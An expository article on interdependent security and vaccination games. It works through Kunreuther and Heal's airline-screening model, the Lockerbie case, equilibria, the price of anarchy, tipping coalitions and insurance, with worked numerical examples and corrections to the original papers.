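# Interdependent security games and vaccination games: why individually rational protection falls short of the social optimum

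## Protection decisions that depend on other people

An interdependent security game models people or firms who each decide whether to pay for protection against a bad event, when each one's safety also depends on what the others decide. Economists use these games to study airline security, computer viruses, fires in blocks of flats and other dangers that spread from one party to another. Vaccination games apply the same idea to infectious disease. Studies usually find that people who each choose sensibly for themselves end up with less protection than they would have chosen together. The size of the shortfall depends on how the harm spreads and what the protection blocks.

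### The suitcase from Malta

On 21 December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The High Court of Justiciary's appeal judgment, *Abdelbaset Ali Mohmed Al Megrahi against Her Majesty's Advocate* (2002), describes the route that the trial judges accepted. The suitcase left Malta unaccompanied that morning on an Air Malta flight. At Frankfurt, it went through the automated baggage system and onto a Pan Am feeder flight to London. At Heathrow, handlers moved bags from the feeder flight into a container and drove it straight to the New York aircraft. The judges never learned how the suitcase got onto the plane in Malta, which they called a "major difficulty" for the prosecution, but they still convicted a member of the Libyan intelligence service.

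The change of airline at Frankfurt is what matters for the theory. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still carry bags that another airline accepted. Its safety therefore depends partly on the most careless airline it exchanges luggage with.

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal asked whether firms have enough reason to pay for protection when their risk depends on what other firms do. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to install a baggage-screening system. They concluded that the airline has less reason to screen when other airlines don't, because screening reduces its risk by less if a bomb can still arrive from another airline.

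The economists' account of the Lockerbie bombing is slightly oversimplified. It says that nobody inspected the transferred bag at either Frankfurt or Heathrow, and that El Al was the only airline that screened bags from other carriers. According to the High Court of Justiciary, Pan Am did x-ray bags arriving from other airlines at Frankfurt, but it did not match them to passengers as it did its own. The x-ray operator on duty that afternoon had had little training, and one of his checks on an electrical device was whether it had a plug. The economists seem to be right about Heathrow, because by then the suitcase was simply moving from one Pan Am flight to another. At Frankfurt, though, Pan Am had bought some protection against other airlines' bags, and it failed. The model assumes that an airline can do nothing about transferred bags because there is no time to examine them between flights.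 Treating poor screening as no screening is probably harmless, but the assumption is not literally true of this case.

### Other risks with the same structure

In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) list three features a risk must have for this analysis to apply. First, the bad event either happens or does not, and a second one adds nothing, since a plane can be destroyed only once. Second, each party's risk depends on the choices of others. Third, the event happens by chance, often with a very small probability. Many risks besides those from airline luggage have these features.

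In a block of flats, a sprinkler deals with fires that start in its own flat, but a fire that starts next door can still damage that flat. How far a fire spreads determines how many neighbours each resident has to worry about. The insurance agent for the apartment building where Heal lived told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor it starts on, damages two floors above through smoke and flames, and damages two below through the water used to put it out.

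On a computer network, a virus that gets in through one machine can infect the rest, however well their owners guard against attacks from outside. Heal and Kunreuther compare the suitcase bomb in the baggage problem to the children's game of pass the parcel, because the bomb can travel but explodes only once and destroys one plane. A virus is worse in this respect because it can damage every machine it reaches, so each extra careless owner adds to everyone's danger.

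One division can bankrupt a whole firm. Nick Leeson, a single trader in Singapore, brought down the British merchant bank Barings, including its careful branches. A division head who knows that her colleagues are taking reckless risks therefore has less reason to spend money controlling her own.

Kunreuther and Heal's 2002 list also includes vaccines, where one person's protection spares others an infection, and burglar alarms, where a visible alarm sends the burglar to a different house. The 2003 paper adds research spending, where a firm may prefer to wait for a rival's discovery, and electric power grids, where an overload in one network can shut down its neighbours. Vaccines, burglar alarms and research differ from luggage in important ways, and explaining why requires some terms from game theory.

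### Games, equilibria and what they cost

In economics, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. For example, two neighbours, Ann and Ben, must each decide whether to fit sprinklers. The numbers here are made up, with risks far higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic easy. Sprinklers cost C = 34, and a fire causes a loss of L = 100. A flat without sprinklers has a direct risk p = 0.4 of starting a fire and a transfer risk q = 0.3 of passing a fire to the flat next door. Sprinklers stop fires that start in their own flat but not fires that spread from the neighbour's.

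| Ann | Ben | Ann's expected cost | Ben's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers | Sprinklers | 34 | 34 | 68 |
| Sprinklers | None | 64 | 40 | 104 |
| None | Sprinklers | 40 | 64 | 104 |
| None | None | 58 | 58 | 116 |

An expected cost weights each possible loss by its probability, so a 0.4 risk of losing 100 counts as 40. If Ann has sprinklers and Ben does not, she pays 34 for the sprinklers and expects to lose another 30 to his fires. In the bottom row, Ann has no sprinklers and expects to lose 40 to her own fires. If Ben has none either, his fires add only 18 rather than 30, because in 40% of cases her flat has already burned, leaving nothing more to lose.

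A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two *pure* equilibria, meaning ones in which neither player chooses at random. If both neighbours have sprinklers, Ann would raise her cost from 34 to 40 by doing without. If neither has them, she would raise her cost from 58 to 64 by fitting them alone. Both neighbours can therefore act sensibly and still face costs of 58 each, when 34 each was possible.

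There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which players randomise. If Ben tosses a fair coin to decide, Ann's average cost is 49 with or without sprinklers, so she may as well toss a coin too, and the same holds for Ben. Kunreuther and Heal use "mixed equilibrium" differently, for an outcome in which some players invest and others do not, all of them with certainty. In standard usage that is a pure equilibrium.

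The neighbours do not just do what is best for both because each considers only their own cost. If Ben takes his sprinklers out, starting from the top row of the table, his own cost goes up by 6 and Ann's goes up by 30. That 30 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that one player's choice creates for someone else and that the player ignores. The *social cost*, in the last column, is the sum of everyone's expected costs, and the *social optimum* is the set of choices that minimises it. Here the optimum is sprinklers in both flats, with a social cost of 68.

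Two ratios measure how far an equilibrium falls short. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. For Ann and Ben, it is 116/68, or about 1.7. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead, and here it is 1 because the best equilibrium is the optimum. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, interpret the best equilibrium as the best plan that somebody could propose and that no player would then want to leave. Since that plan is the optimum here, a residents' meeting could solve the whole problem by agreeing on it.

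If the price of sprinklers rises to 45, each neighbour does better without them whatever the other does (a cost of 40 against 45 if the other has them, and 58 against 75 if not). The only equilibrium is now for neither to have sprinklers, at a total cost of 116, while sprinklers in both flats would cost 90. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both about 1.3. The price of anarchy alone is a poor guide to how serious a group's problem is, because here it has fallen from 1.7 while the problem has become harder to fix. A meeting between the neighbours no longer helps, and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine or a subsidy.

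### Complements and substitutes

With the original numbers, and before subtracting their price, sprinklers reduce Ann's expected loss by 28 (from 58 to 30) if Ben has none and by 40 (from 40 to zero) if he has them. Because Ben's protection makes hers more worthwhile, economists call their choices *strategic complements*.

Suppose instead that the danger is a disease, with the same p, q and L, and that the protection is a vaccine that works perfectly against infection from Ben or from anywhere else. If Ben is unvaccinated, the vaccine saves Ann 58. If Ben is vaccinated, it saves her only 40, because he can't infect her. His protection makes hers less worthwhile, so the two choices are *strategic substitutes*. This case differs from the previous one only in that Ann's protection also blocks the harm that comes from other people.

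Heal and Kunreuther class baggage screening, computer security and the control of bankruptcy risk as complements, and vaccination and research spending as substitutes. With complements, either everyone or no one tends to invest in protection, and one party that starts may lead the others to follow. With substitutes, each person's protection reduces other people's incentive to protect themselves, so even in a group of identical people, some may get vaccinated while others rely on them.

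An imperfect vaccine seems to belong with the substitutes, although *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, a later, less technical account by Heal and Kunreuther, groups it with the complements because a vaccinated person may still catch the disease from others. If the vaccine does nothing in one recipient out of ten, it still saves Ann about 52 when Ben is unvaccinated and about 38 when he is vaccinated, so their choices remain substitutes. They would be complements only if the vaccine failed specifically against infection from other people while still working against other sources. Vaccines don't normally fail in this way, though sprinklers do.

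A visible burglar alarm pushes burglars towards houses without one, which gives the owners of those houses more reason to buy an alarm, so alarms are complements. The externality is harmful, because Ben's alarm makes Ann less safe, whereas his protection in the sprinkler game made her safer. Households could therefore, in principle, buy too many visible alarms. The effect of protection on the neighbours' safety is separate from its effect on their motive to copy it. Heal and Kunreuther (2003) blur this distinction slightly by calling the externalities of vaccination "negative", meaning that other people's vaccination weakens one's own motive to get vaccinated. In the ordinary sense of the term, vaccination has a large positive externality.

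### Kinds of evidence

The reasoning so far assumes that people compare expected costs and pick the lower one, but Heal and Kunreuther doubt that everyone decides this way. They later cited laboratory and field studies in which many people turn down protection because they are short-sighted or short of money, and noted that others buy it for peace of mind. Research on the size of the shortfall therefore draws on several kinds of evidence, not all of which bear on the same question.

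A mathematical proof can show what follows from a set of assumptions for every network or every list of costs at once, but not whether real airlines or patients meet those assumptions. A model fitted to data, such as airline traffic records or surveys of how risky people think influenza is, gives a realistic estimate of the shortfall if people choose as the model assumes. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets C, L, p and q and can observe directly whether volunteers play an equilibrium, though they play only for small sums. Field measurements, such as counts of car thefts in cities where some owners have fitted hidden tracking devices, can capture the actual externality on other people, but finding the social optimum from them requires further assumptions about what protection costs and how it would work at untried levels.

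## The Kunreuther and Heal model

The example of Ann and Ben's sprinklers is one case of Kunreuther and Heal's model. The general model gives the exact price at which two rational firms stop buying protection, and it extends to any number of firms.

### Two airlines

Kunreuther and Heal start with two identical airlines that each decide, once and without consulting the other, whether to install baggage screening. Screening costs C per trip. On any trip, an airline without screening has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability q of loading one that it transfers to the other airline, where it destroys that airline's plane. Screening removes both dangers from the airline's own bags but does nothing about bags that arrive from the other airline. Both airlines know these numbers and are risk-neutral, meaning that a 20% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad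 for them as losing 200 for certain. A second bomb on the same plane adds nothing to the damage from the first.

An airline's expected cost then depends on who screens:

- If both airlines screen, each pays C.
- If only one screens, it pays C and still expects to lose qL to the other airline's bombs. The airline that doesn't screen expects to lose pL to its own.
- If neither screens, each expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL.

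The factor (1 − p) appears because, as with Ann's flat, a plane that is already lost can't be lost again. Heal and Kunreuther (2002), in *You Can Only Die Once*, illustrate this with two airlines that are each certain to load a bomb. Each bomb is equally likely to stay on board or move to the other airline. If both bombs stay or both move, the airlines lose two planes. If only one moves, both bombs end up on the same plane and the airlines lose one. The two bombs therefore destroy an average of 1.5 planes.

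In the economists' main example, p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and C = 185.

| Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 1's expected cost | Airline 2's expected cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens | Screens | 185 | 185 | 370 |
| Screens | Does not | 285 | 200 | 485 |
| Does not | Screens | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| Does not | Does not | 280 | 280 | 560 |

If airline 2 screens, screening lowers airline 1's cost from 200 to 185. If airline 2 doesn't, screening raises airline 1's cost from 280 to 285. Both airlines screening is therefore an equilibrium, and so is neither screening. The total cost is 560 when neither screens and 370, the optimum, when both do, so the price of anarchy is about 1.5 and the price of stability is 1. When neither screens, each airline pays 95 more than it would if both did, but screening alone would cost it another 5.

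### How the price of screening changes the game

If the other airline also screens, screening is worth pL to an airline, or 200 in the example. If the other doesn't, screening is worth only p(1 − q)L, or 180. The difference is pqL, or 20, because both airlines' bombs would sometimes have reached the same plane, and removing only one of them would not prevent the loss.

These two values and the cost of 280 when neither screens divide the possible prices into four ranges. In the first, screening is a *dominant* choice, meaning it is the best one whatever the other airline does.

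| Price of screening, C | Equilibrium | Social optimum | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | Both screen | 1 | 1 |
| 180 to 200 | Both screen, or neither does | Both screen | Falls from 1.56 to 1.4 | 1 |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens | Both screen | Falls from 1.4 to 1 | Falls from 1.4 to 1 |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | Neither screens | 1 | 1 |

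When screening costs between 180 and 200, the airlines have a coordination problem, and each would screen if it expected the other to. From 200 to 280, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Ann and Ben were when sprinklers cost 45. Above 280, screening costs more than all the damage it prevents.

It is never optimal for just one airline to screen. The total cost would be C + 300, which is less than the cost of both screening only if C is above 300, and less than the cost of neither screening only if C is below 260.

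Whenever both equilibria exist, each airline is better off in the one with screening. Screening is an equilibrium only if its price is below pL, while an airline in the equilibrium without screening loses pL to its own bombs and more to the other airline's. Kunreuther and Heal proved this in 2004 for a more general model with any number of players. That version also correctly gives the coordination range as p(1 − q)L < C < pL. The December 2002 manuscript reverses the two ends at one point, giving a condition that no price could satisfy.

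The optimum in the table counts only the airlines' own costs. If a crash also harms passengers and people on the ground, and the airline doesn't pay for all of that harm, society is better off with screening at some prices above 280 too. The airlines wouldn't agree to it among themselves, because both are still better off without it at those prices.

### How important is the coordination problem?

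Kunreuther and Heal emphasize the coordination range because it distinguishes their game from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, persuading one airline to screen may be enough to bring in the other. But in their example the coordination range is 20 wide and the prisoner's dilemma range is 80 wide, and the imbalance is far greater with smaller probabilities. Suppose p and q are each one in a million per trip and a lost plane costs $1 billion. Screening is then worth $1,000 per trip if the other airline screens, and a tenth of a cent less if it doesn't. The coordination range is therefore a tenth of a cent wide, while the prisoner's dilemma range runs from $1,000 to almost $2,000.

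For two airlines, then, the coordination problem seems to matter little if the probabilities are as small as the economists suggest. It becomes larger if we count the loss over a longer period. In an earlier version of the paper, Kunreuther and Heal noted that a single act of terrorism was enough to lead to the end of Pan Am. If L is the loss of the whole company, the relevant p and q are the chances of a fatal attack over many years, which are much higher than the chances per trip. Even so, the coordination range is only a fraction q of the value of screening. The problem also becomes larger if the two losses tend to happen together. The model treats them as independent, but the same market crash may hurt all the divisions of a bank, and a careful division would then often have failed with the others anyway.

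The earlier version also has a different example, with p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and C = 95. Each airline still loses 280 if neither screens, but most of the danger comes from the other airline. The price of anarchy is 560/190, or about 2.9, compared with 1.5 in the later example. In general, the two-player price of anarchy can get as high as 1 + q/[p(1 − q)], when C is just above the price at which screening stops being dominant. This value has no upper limit because p can be arbitrarily small compared with q, so the bad equilibrium can be very costly even when the range of prices that produces it is narrow.

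### When losses add up

The coordination range exists only because the model assumes that a second loss does no further damage. Heal and Kunreuther show this by comparing two kinds of pollution, each involving two neighbouring countries, with p = 0.1 and L = 1,000.

In the first case, the pollution is acid rain. Each country suffers equally from its own emissions and its neighbour's, and more acid rain is always worse. If neither country cleans up, each expects to lose 200. Cleaning up saves a country 100 whatever its neighbour does, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if cleaning up costs each of them between 100 and 200. There is no coordination problem at any cost.

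In the second case, the danger is a nuclear meltdown, which would contaminate both countries so badly that a second meltdown would make no difference. If neither country invests in safeguards, each expects to lose 190 rather than 200. Safeguards are worth 100 to a country if its neighbour has them and 90 if it doesn't. The countries now face a coordination problem if safeguards cost between 90 and 100, and a prisoner's dilemma if they cost between 100 and 190.

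The 2004 model covers intermediate cases with a parameter that runs from 0, when losses add up fully, to 1, when a second loss adds nothing. The coordination range is pqL times this parameter wide. If a second bomb did half as much damage as the first, the airlines in the main example would have a coordination problem only at prices from 190 to 200.

### Any number of players

Suppose there are n identical players, and that k of the others are unprotected. Each unprotected player has a probability δ of passing a loss to any given player. The computer scientists Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, make explicit that all these sources of risk are statistically independent. The chance that a player escapes all k of them is therefore (1 − δ) multiplied by itself k times, and the expected loss that the others impose on a protected player is

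X = [1 − (1 − δ)^k]L.

A player who invests pays C + X. A player who doesn't invest expects to lose pL + (1 − p)X, because the others can harm it only if it has escaped its own direct risk. Investing is cheaper when

C < p(L − X) = pL(1 − δ)^k.

The right-hand side is the value of protection, which falls with each additional unprotected player. With one other player and δ = q, it equals 200 if that player is protected and 180 if not, as in the two-airline game.

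In any pure equilibrium, identical players either all invest in protection or all go without it. Suppose instead that some invest and others don't, leaving u players unprotected. Each investor faces u unprotected others, while each player who hasn't invested faces only u − 1, because it doesn't count itself. Protection is worth more when fewer others are unprotected, so it is worth strictly more to the players without it than to those who bought it. If the price is low enough that the investors are willing to pay it, the others would gain by investing too, so the split can't be an equilibrium. Players who randomise can also be in equilibrium.

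The proof requires the players' choices to be complements, so it doesn't apply to a fully effective vaccine. It also requires the players to be identical. Two airlines with different costs can have an equilibrium in which only one screens, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that their costs must differ by at least pqL. In the main example pqL is 20, so only one airline might screen if it could install screening for 175 and the other had to pay 205.

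### A bomb and a virus

An airline that passes on a bomb can pass it to only one of the other n − 1 airlines, so if it chooses among them at random, δ = q/(n − 1). A computer virus can reach all the other machines, so δ = q however many there are. When nobody else is protected, the expected externality on a protected player is

- {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)}L for a bomb, and
- [1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)]L for a virus.

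The two are the same when n = 2. The next table keeps p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000 and increases the number of players.

| Players | Bomb: protection is dominant below | Bomb: cost to each if nobody protects | Virus: protection is dominant below | Virus: cost to each if nobody protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 280 | 180 | 280 |
| 5 | 180.7 | 277 | 131.2 | 475 |
| 10 | 180.9 | 277 | 77.5 | 690 |
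| 20 | 180.9 | 276 | 27.0 | 892 |
| 50 | 180.9 | 276 | 1.1 | 995 |

For the bomb, adding airlines barely reduces the externality. It falls only because several bombs can now reach the same airline at once, and only one of them causes a loss. Kunreuther and Heal instead attribute the fall to a transferred bag being less likely to reach any particular airline when there are more of them. But more airlines are also sending bags, and the two effects cancel out, so an airline still receives q bombs per trip on average. As n grows, the externality approaches (1 − e^(−q))L, which is about 95 here.

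With the virus, each extra machine is a new source of infection for all the others. The expected number of infections reaching a protected machine is (n − 1)q, and as n grows the externality approaches L, the whole value of the machine. If only one owner out of 50 protects a machine, that owner saves almost nothing, because the machine will almost certainly catch the virus from another one.

This makes the coordination problem much more serious. Protection is still worth 200 to each player if everyone else has it, whatever the size of the group. The coordination range therefore runs from 77.5 to 200 for ten computers, and for 50 it covers nearly every price below 200. If protection costs 5 and all 50 owners buy it, each pays 5. If none buys it, each expects to lose 995, yet no owner can gain by buying it alone. The price of anarchy is then about 199, while the price of stability is still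 1. At the original price of 185, the price of anarchy is 3.7 for ten computers, compared with 1.5 for ten airlines.

The prisoner's dilemma also gets worse. With ten computers, it occurs at prices from 200 to 690, and agreement alone can't solve the problem at any of those prices.

The good equilibrium is also more fragile for computers than for airlines. At a price of 185, one unprotected machine lowers the value of protection for everyone else to 180, so they would all do better to give it up. With ten airlines, an airline would still want to screen even if six of the other nine didn't.

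Fires are an intermediate case, because they reach only nearby flats and a taller building doesn't increase the danger to any one of them. If each floor has one flat and a fire can spread two floors up and two floors down, a flat in the middle is exposed to fires from four others. With the same numbers as before, installing sprinklers in that flat is worth 131.2 if none of the four has them, whether the building has ten floors or a hundred.

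Several published statements about these limits need correcting. The December 2002 manuscript gives the externality for ten airlines as 19.1, but its own formula gives 95.7. The smaller figure seems to be the externality multiplied by p, and this product is the amount by which the other airlines' behaviour reduces the value of screening. The resulting threshold of 180.9 is right, but the manuscript's later discussion of fines gives it as 80.9.

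A more misleading error concerns the case where there are many airlines and q is close to 1, which makes the externality about 63% of L. Heal and Kunreuther's *You Can Only Die Once* states that the benefit of screening then falls to 63% of what it would be without contagion, and their *Game Theory and Interdependencies* repeats the claim. The benefit actually falls to 37%, because it is p times what remains of L after subtracting the externality.

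The April 2002 version also has a proposition that protecting against a virus can never be dominant if it costs anything, which is true only in the limit of an infinitely large network. With ten computers, protection is dominant at any price below 77.5.

### Which assumptions matter

The assumption that screening does nothing about transferred bags is crucial. Suppose an airline's screening also catches a fraction e of the bombs that arrive from the other airline. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening is now worth p(1 − q)L + eqL, which is more than pL whenever e exceeds p. In the main example, screening that caught more than a fifth of transferred bombs would turn the airlines' choices from complements into substitutes. If p were one in a million, catching slightly more than one in a million would be enough.

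Poor screening of transferred bags, like Pan Am's at Frankfurt, prevents hardly any more damage than no screening, but it could change the type of game. Kearns and Ortiz write that relaxing the assumption that investment perfectly removes direct risk, but not indirect risk, has no qualitative effect on the model. That is right if screening misses some bombs in the airline's own bags, but not if it catches enough of those in bags transferred from other airlines. The virus game is more robust to this change. With ten computers, protection that also stopped a fifth of the infections from other machines would be worth 162 if nobody else had it, still less than the 200 it is worth if everyone does.

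The virus formula has a different weakness, which is that it lets an infection travel only one step, from the machine where it starts to another machine. A protected machine that catches the virus from inside the network doesn't pass it on. Kunreuther and Heal make the same assumption about luggage, where it is fairly natural because most bags change airlines only once or twice. Real viruses keep spreading, so the formula probably understates the danger from unprotected machines when few machines are directly linked.

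The assumption of full information is implausible for terrorism. If screening costs 185, two airlines have a coordination problem only when p is between 0.185 and about 0.206. If they think p is lower, neither will screen, and if they think it is higher, both will. Nobody can estimate the probability of a bomb that precisely, so whether the airlines screen would depend much more on their beliefs about terrorists than on their beliefs about each other. For a virus on a large network, the range is wide enough that the coordination problem would remain despite estimation errors of this size.

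The model also has only one period, in which both airlines decide at the same time. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that a real screening system requires a large upfront payment and then lasts for years. If airline 1 could install its system first and airline 2 could see it, airline 2 would follow at any price below 200. Airline 1 can predict this, so it would install the system, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. Moving first doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma range, where airline 2 would benefit from the safer luggage without installing a system of its own.

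The model also makes protection all or nothing. Suppose instead that an airline could remove any fraction x of the danger from its own bags at a cost of 185x². Removing all of it would still cost 185, but the first improvements would be cheap. In the only equilibrium, each airline would remove 51% of the danger, compared with an optimum of 79%, and the price of anarchy would be 1.07. The shortfall would be much smaller, but there would no longer be a good equilibrium for the airlines to agree on. If the cost were proportional to x, all or nothing would again be the best choice and both original equilibria would return.

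*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) describes a two-player game in which players can also choose any level of protection, but each player's protection directly covers the other, so they free-ride. If full protection costs exactly what safety is worth, a player who expects no help buys half of full protection. In equilibrium, each expects some help and buys only a third. Both would be better off if neither expected help and each bought half.

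Finally, the model holds p and q fixed whatever the airlines do. This assumption fits fires better than terrorism, because a terrorist may look for an airline that doesn't screen. Kunreuther and Heal argue that this gives each airline more reason to screen as others start to, and *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) adds deliberate attacks to the model. Protection against such an attacker can also harm others by diverting the attack to them. In *Multidefender Security Games* (2015), defenders whose systems are only weakly linked tend to buy too much security.

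## Ways to move a group from no protection to protection

The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's first model are identical, so each has the same influence on the others. Real airlines differ in their screening costs and in how many bags they transfer to other airlines, so a few may matter much more than the rest. In their general model of 2004, Kunreuther and Heal gave each player its own cost, loss and risks. They asked which players someone would have to persuade to invest in protection before all the others followed voluntarily.

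### Tipping the bad equilibrium

Each player in the general model has a threshold, the highest cost at which it would buy protection given what the others are doing. When one player buys protection, the others' thresholds rise. Full protection and no protection are both equilibria if every player's cost is above its threshold when nobody else has protection and below it when everybody else does.

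A *critical coalition*, or tipping set, is a group whose investment raises every other player's threshold above that player's cost. Kunreuther and Heal give an example with three airlines, each of which loses 1,000 if a bomb destroys its plane.

| | Airlines 1 and 2 (each) | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Risk of passing a bomb to each other airline | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
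| Threshold if no other airline screens | 63 | 162 |
| Expected cost if nobody screens | 433 | 352 |
| Expected cost if everybody screens | 85 | 200 |

At first no airline screens, because each airline's cost is above its threshold. Airline 3 is a critical coalition on its own, because if it starts screening, the threshold for airlines 1 and 2 rises from 63 to at least 90, and each of them then screens whatever the other does.

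Airline 3 must be paid at least 38 to screen first, which is the gap between its cost and its threshold. The textbook remedy, a *Pigouvian subsidy*, would pay it for all the harm its screening spares the others. That is 486 here, so tipping is much cheaper. Airlines 1 and 2 each end up 348 better off, so they could profitably pay airline 3 themselves, as Kunreuther and Heal point out.

The payment can stop once the others have followed, because airline 3's threshold is then exactly 200, the same as its cost. If screening cost it 210, it would drop out as soon as the payments ended, the threshold for airlines 1 and 2 would fall to 70, and they would drop out too. A permanent payment of slightly more than 10 to airline 3 would then keep all three screening. Heal and Kunreuther noted in 2003 that other players can't tip a player who prefers no protection whatever they do, so a tax or some other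 policy has to move it.

Tipping works only when the players' choices are complements, so it can't happen when losses fully add up, as with acid rain, or when the protection is a fully effective vaccine.

### The smallest coalition and the cheapest one

A *minimum critical coalition* is a critical coalition with the fewest possible members. Kunreuther and Heal claim that it is also the cheapest one to pay. They assume that each member expects nobody else to change and therefore demands the full gap between its cost and its initial threshold. They argue that the cheapest coalition cannot contain a member it could do without, because leaving that member out would save money.

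This argument shows only that the cheapest coalition has no unnecessary members. A different coalition might still have fewer. Suppose that screening costs 80 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3, with the same risks as before. Airline 3 can still tip the others, at a price of 37. But airlines 1 and 2 can now tip airline 3 together, and paying both costs only 34. The cheapest coalition therefore has two members, even though the smallest has one.

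*Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) makes a distinction that the earlier proof lacks. A tipping set is *minimal* if no part of it would be enough to cause tipping, and *smallest* if no other tipping set has fewer members. Even so, the abstract of the published general model, *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), repeats the claim that the smallest coalition is the cheapest. A government with a limited budget should compare the actual payments that different tipping sets would require.

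### Cascades

In a cascade, one player's change persuades a second, the two together persuade a third, and so on. Kunreuther and Heal get one by raising airline 2's cost from 85 to 95 in their original example. When airline 3 starts screening, the others' threshold rises to 90. That is enough for airline 1, whose cost is 85, but not for airline 2. Once airline 1 screens as well, airline 2's threshold rises to 100 and it follows. (Kunreuther and Heal's own text has these two airlines moving in the opposite order, which the numbers don't allow.)

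Cascades reduce the number of players that someone has to persuade. Under the 2004 definition, airline 3 is no longer a critical coalition in this example, because its own change doesn't directly lead airline 2 to protect. The 2006 paper uses a broader definition, under which a group is critical if fixing its members at "protect" makes full protection the only equilibrium. This definition also takes into account players who switch later in the cascade.

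Cascades also complicate the choice of whom to persuade. Both papers conclude that, if each player's protection helps all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the players who cause the most harm to others. This holds when players differ only in how much danger they pass on, but it can fail when their costs differ.

Three computers each have p = 0.2 and L = 1,000. When unprotected, A infects each of the others with probability 0.3, B does so with probability 0.2, and C with probability 0.1. Protection costs 170 for A and C, and 190 for B. If A's owner buys it first, B's threshold rises only to 180 and C's to 160. Both are below cost, so neither owner follows. If B's owner buys first, A's threshold rises to 180 and A's owner follows. C's threshold then rises to 200, and C's owner follows too. A subsidy should therefore go to B, even though A is the most dangerous machine,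 because the other two owners will then buy protection without one.

### Ten identical computers

When players are identical, only the number who protect first matters. Suppose ten computers have p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, and protection costs C = 150. By the formula for identical players, protection is worth 200 × 0.9^k to an owner when k other machines are unprotected. That is 162 with two others unprotected, enough to justify the cost, but only 145.8 with three.

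Someone therefore has to get seven owners to protect their machines before the other three will do so unprompted. With six protected, each of the remaining four still faces three other unprotected machines, but with seven protected, each of the remaining three faces only two. The seven still face three unprotected machines each and would rather drop their protection, so the pressure on them has to last until at least one more owner joins.

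Protection is worth only 77.5 to an owner when nobody else has it. Each of the seven owners therefore has to receive about 72.5 to buy protection, if each expects to be the only one buying it. The next table gives the same calculation at other prices.

| Price of protection | Owners to move first | Total payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 3 | 68 |
| 120 | 5 | 213 |
| 150 | 7 | 508 |
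| 170 | 8 | 740 |
| 190 | 9 | 1,013 |

Tipping is cheap at the low end of this range. At the high end it means paying almost every owner, though even 1,013 is small compared with the benefit. Ten unprotected owners expect to lose about 6,900 in total, while protecting all ten machines costs 1,900 at a price of 190 each.

The payments could also be smaller if the owners decided one at a time and could see what earlier owners had done. At a price of 150, the first owner would still need a payment of 72.5, but the seventh would need only 4.2, and the total would fall from 508 to about 289.

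### When a temporary push is enough

Once all ten owners have protection, it is worth 200 to each of them and costs 150, so the payments can end. Payments can also end in the main two-airline example, at a price of 185, once both airlines have protection.

In a coordination problem like this, changing what players expect of each other may be enough. The owners have to be fairly confident that others will buy protection, though. If each of the other nine buys it independently with the same probability, an owner should buy it at 150 only if that probability is at least 69%. For the two airlines at 185, the threshold is 25%.

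The first player to protect itself also bears a loss until the others follow. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) point out that in a game played only once, no player would tip a bad equilibrium alone, because its best response to everyone else's inaction is to do nothing. A player will go first only if it expects later rounds in which the others' response makes up for its early loss. In their less technical account, they raise the possibility of subsidising first movers.

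In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, confidence that the other airline will screen doesn't help. If screening costs 250, both airlines are better off when both screen (at a cost of 250 each) than when neither does (280 each), but each would save 50 by dropping out while the other continued. A subsidy, fine or inspection regime therefore has to stay in place for as long as airlines would otherwise drop out.

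An example in the 2010 paper accidentally illustrates this. Ten people choose whether to adopt some practice, and an adopter scores one point for every other adopter. Not adopting is worth 0.91 points to person 1, 1.82 to person 2, and so on up to 9.1 for person 10. If person 10 adopts, person 1 follows, then person 2, until everyone has adopted. Heal and Kunreuther call this outcome an equilibrium, but person 10 now has 9 points and could get 9.1 by dropping out. Person 9 would then drop out too, for 8.19 points instead of 8, and the others would follow in turn until no one was left. Person 10 can start the cascade, but needs a permanent reward of at least 0.1 points to have no reason to drop out afterward.

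### Insurance and liability

Kunreuther and Heal warn that if an insurer can't tell whether a customer has been careless, insurance gives the customer less reason to pay for protection, and even an equilibrium in which everyone is protected may disappear. Insurers can limit this effect with deductibles or inspections.

An insurer that does observe screening can offer a lower premium in return. But if each airline has its own insurer and airline 2 doesn't screen, airline 1's screening saves its insurer only 180. The insurer won't cut the premium by more than that, so if screening costs 185, airline 1 still has no reason to screen. Separate insurers therefore don't remove the externality.

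A single insurer covering both airlines can require both to screen and cut each premium by 200. It could cut each by up to 280, the amount it saves per airline when both screen. That would cover even the screening price of 250, provided the airlines couldn't switch to an insurer that didn't require screening. Kunreuther and Heal therefore have in mind a monopolist or a social insurance programme. In a competitive market, one airline could buy a cheaper policy elsewhere and still benefit from the other's screening.

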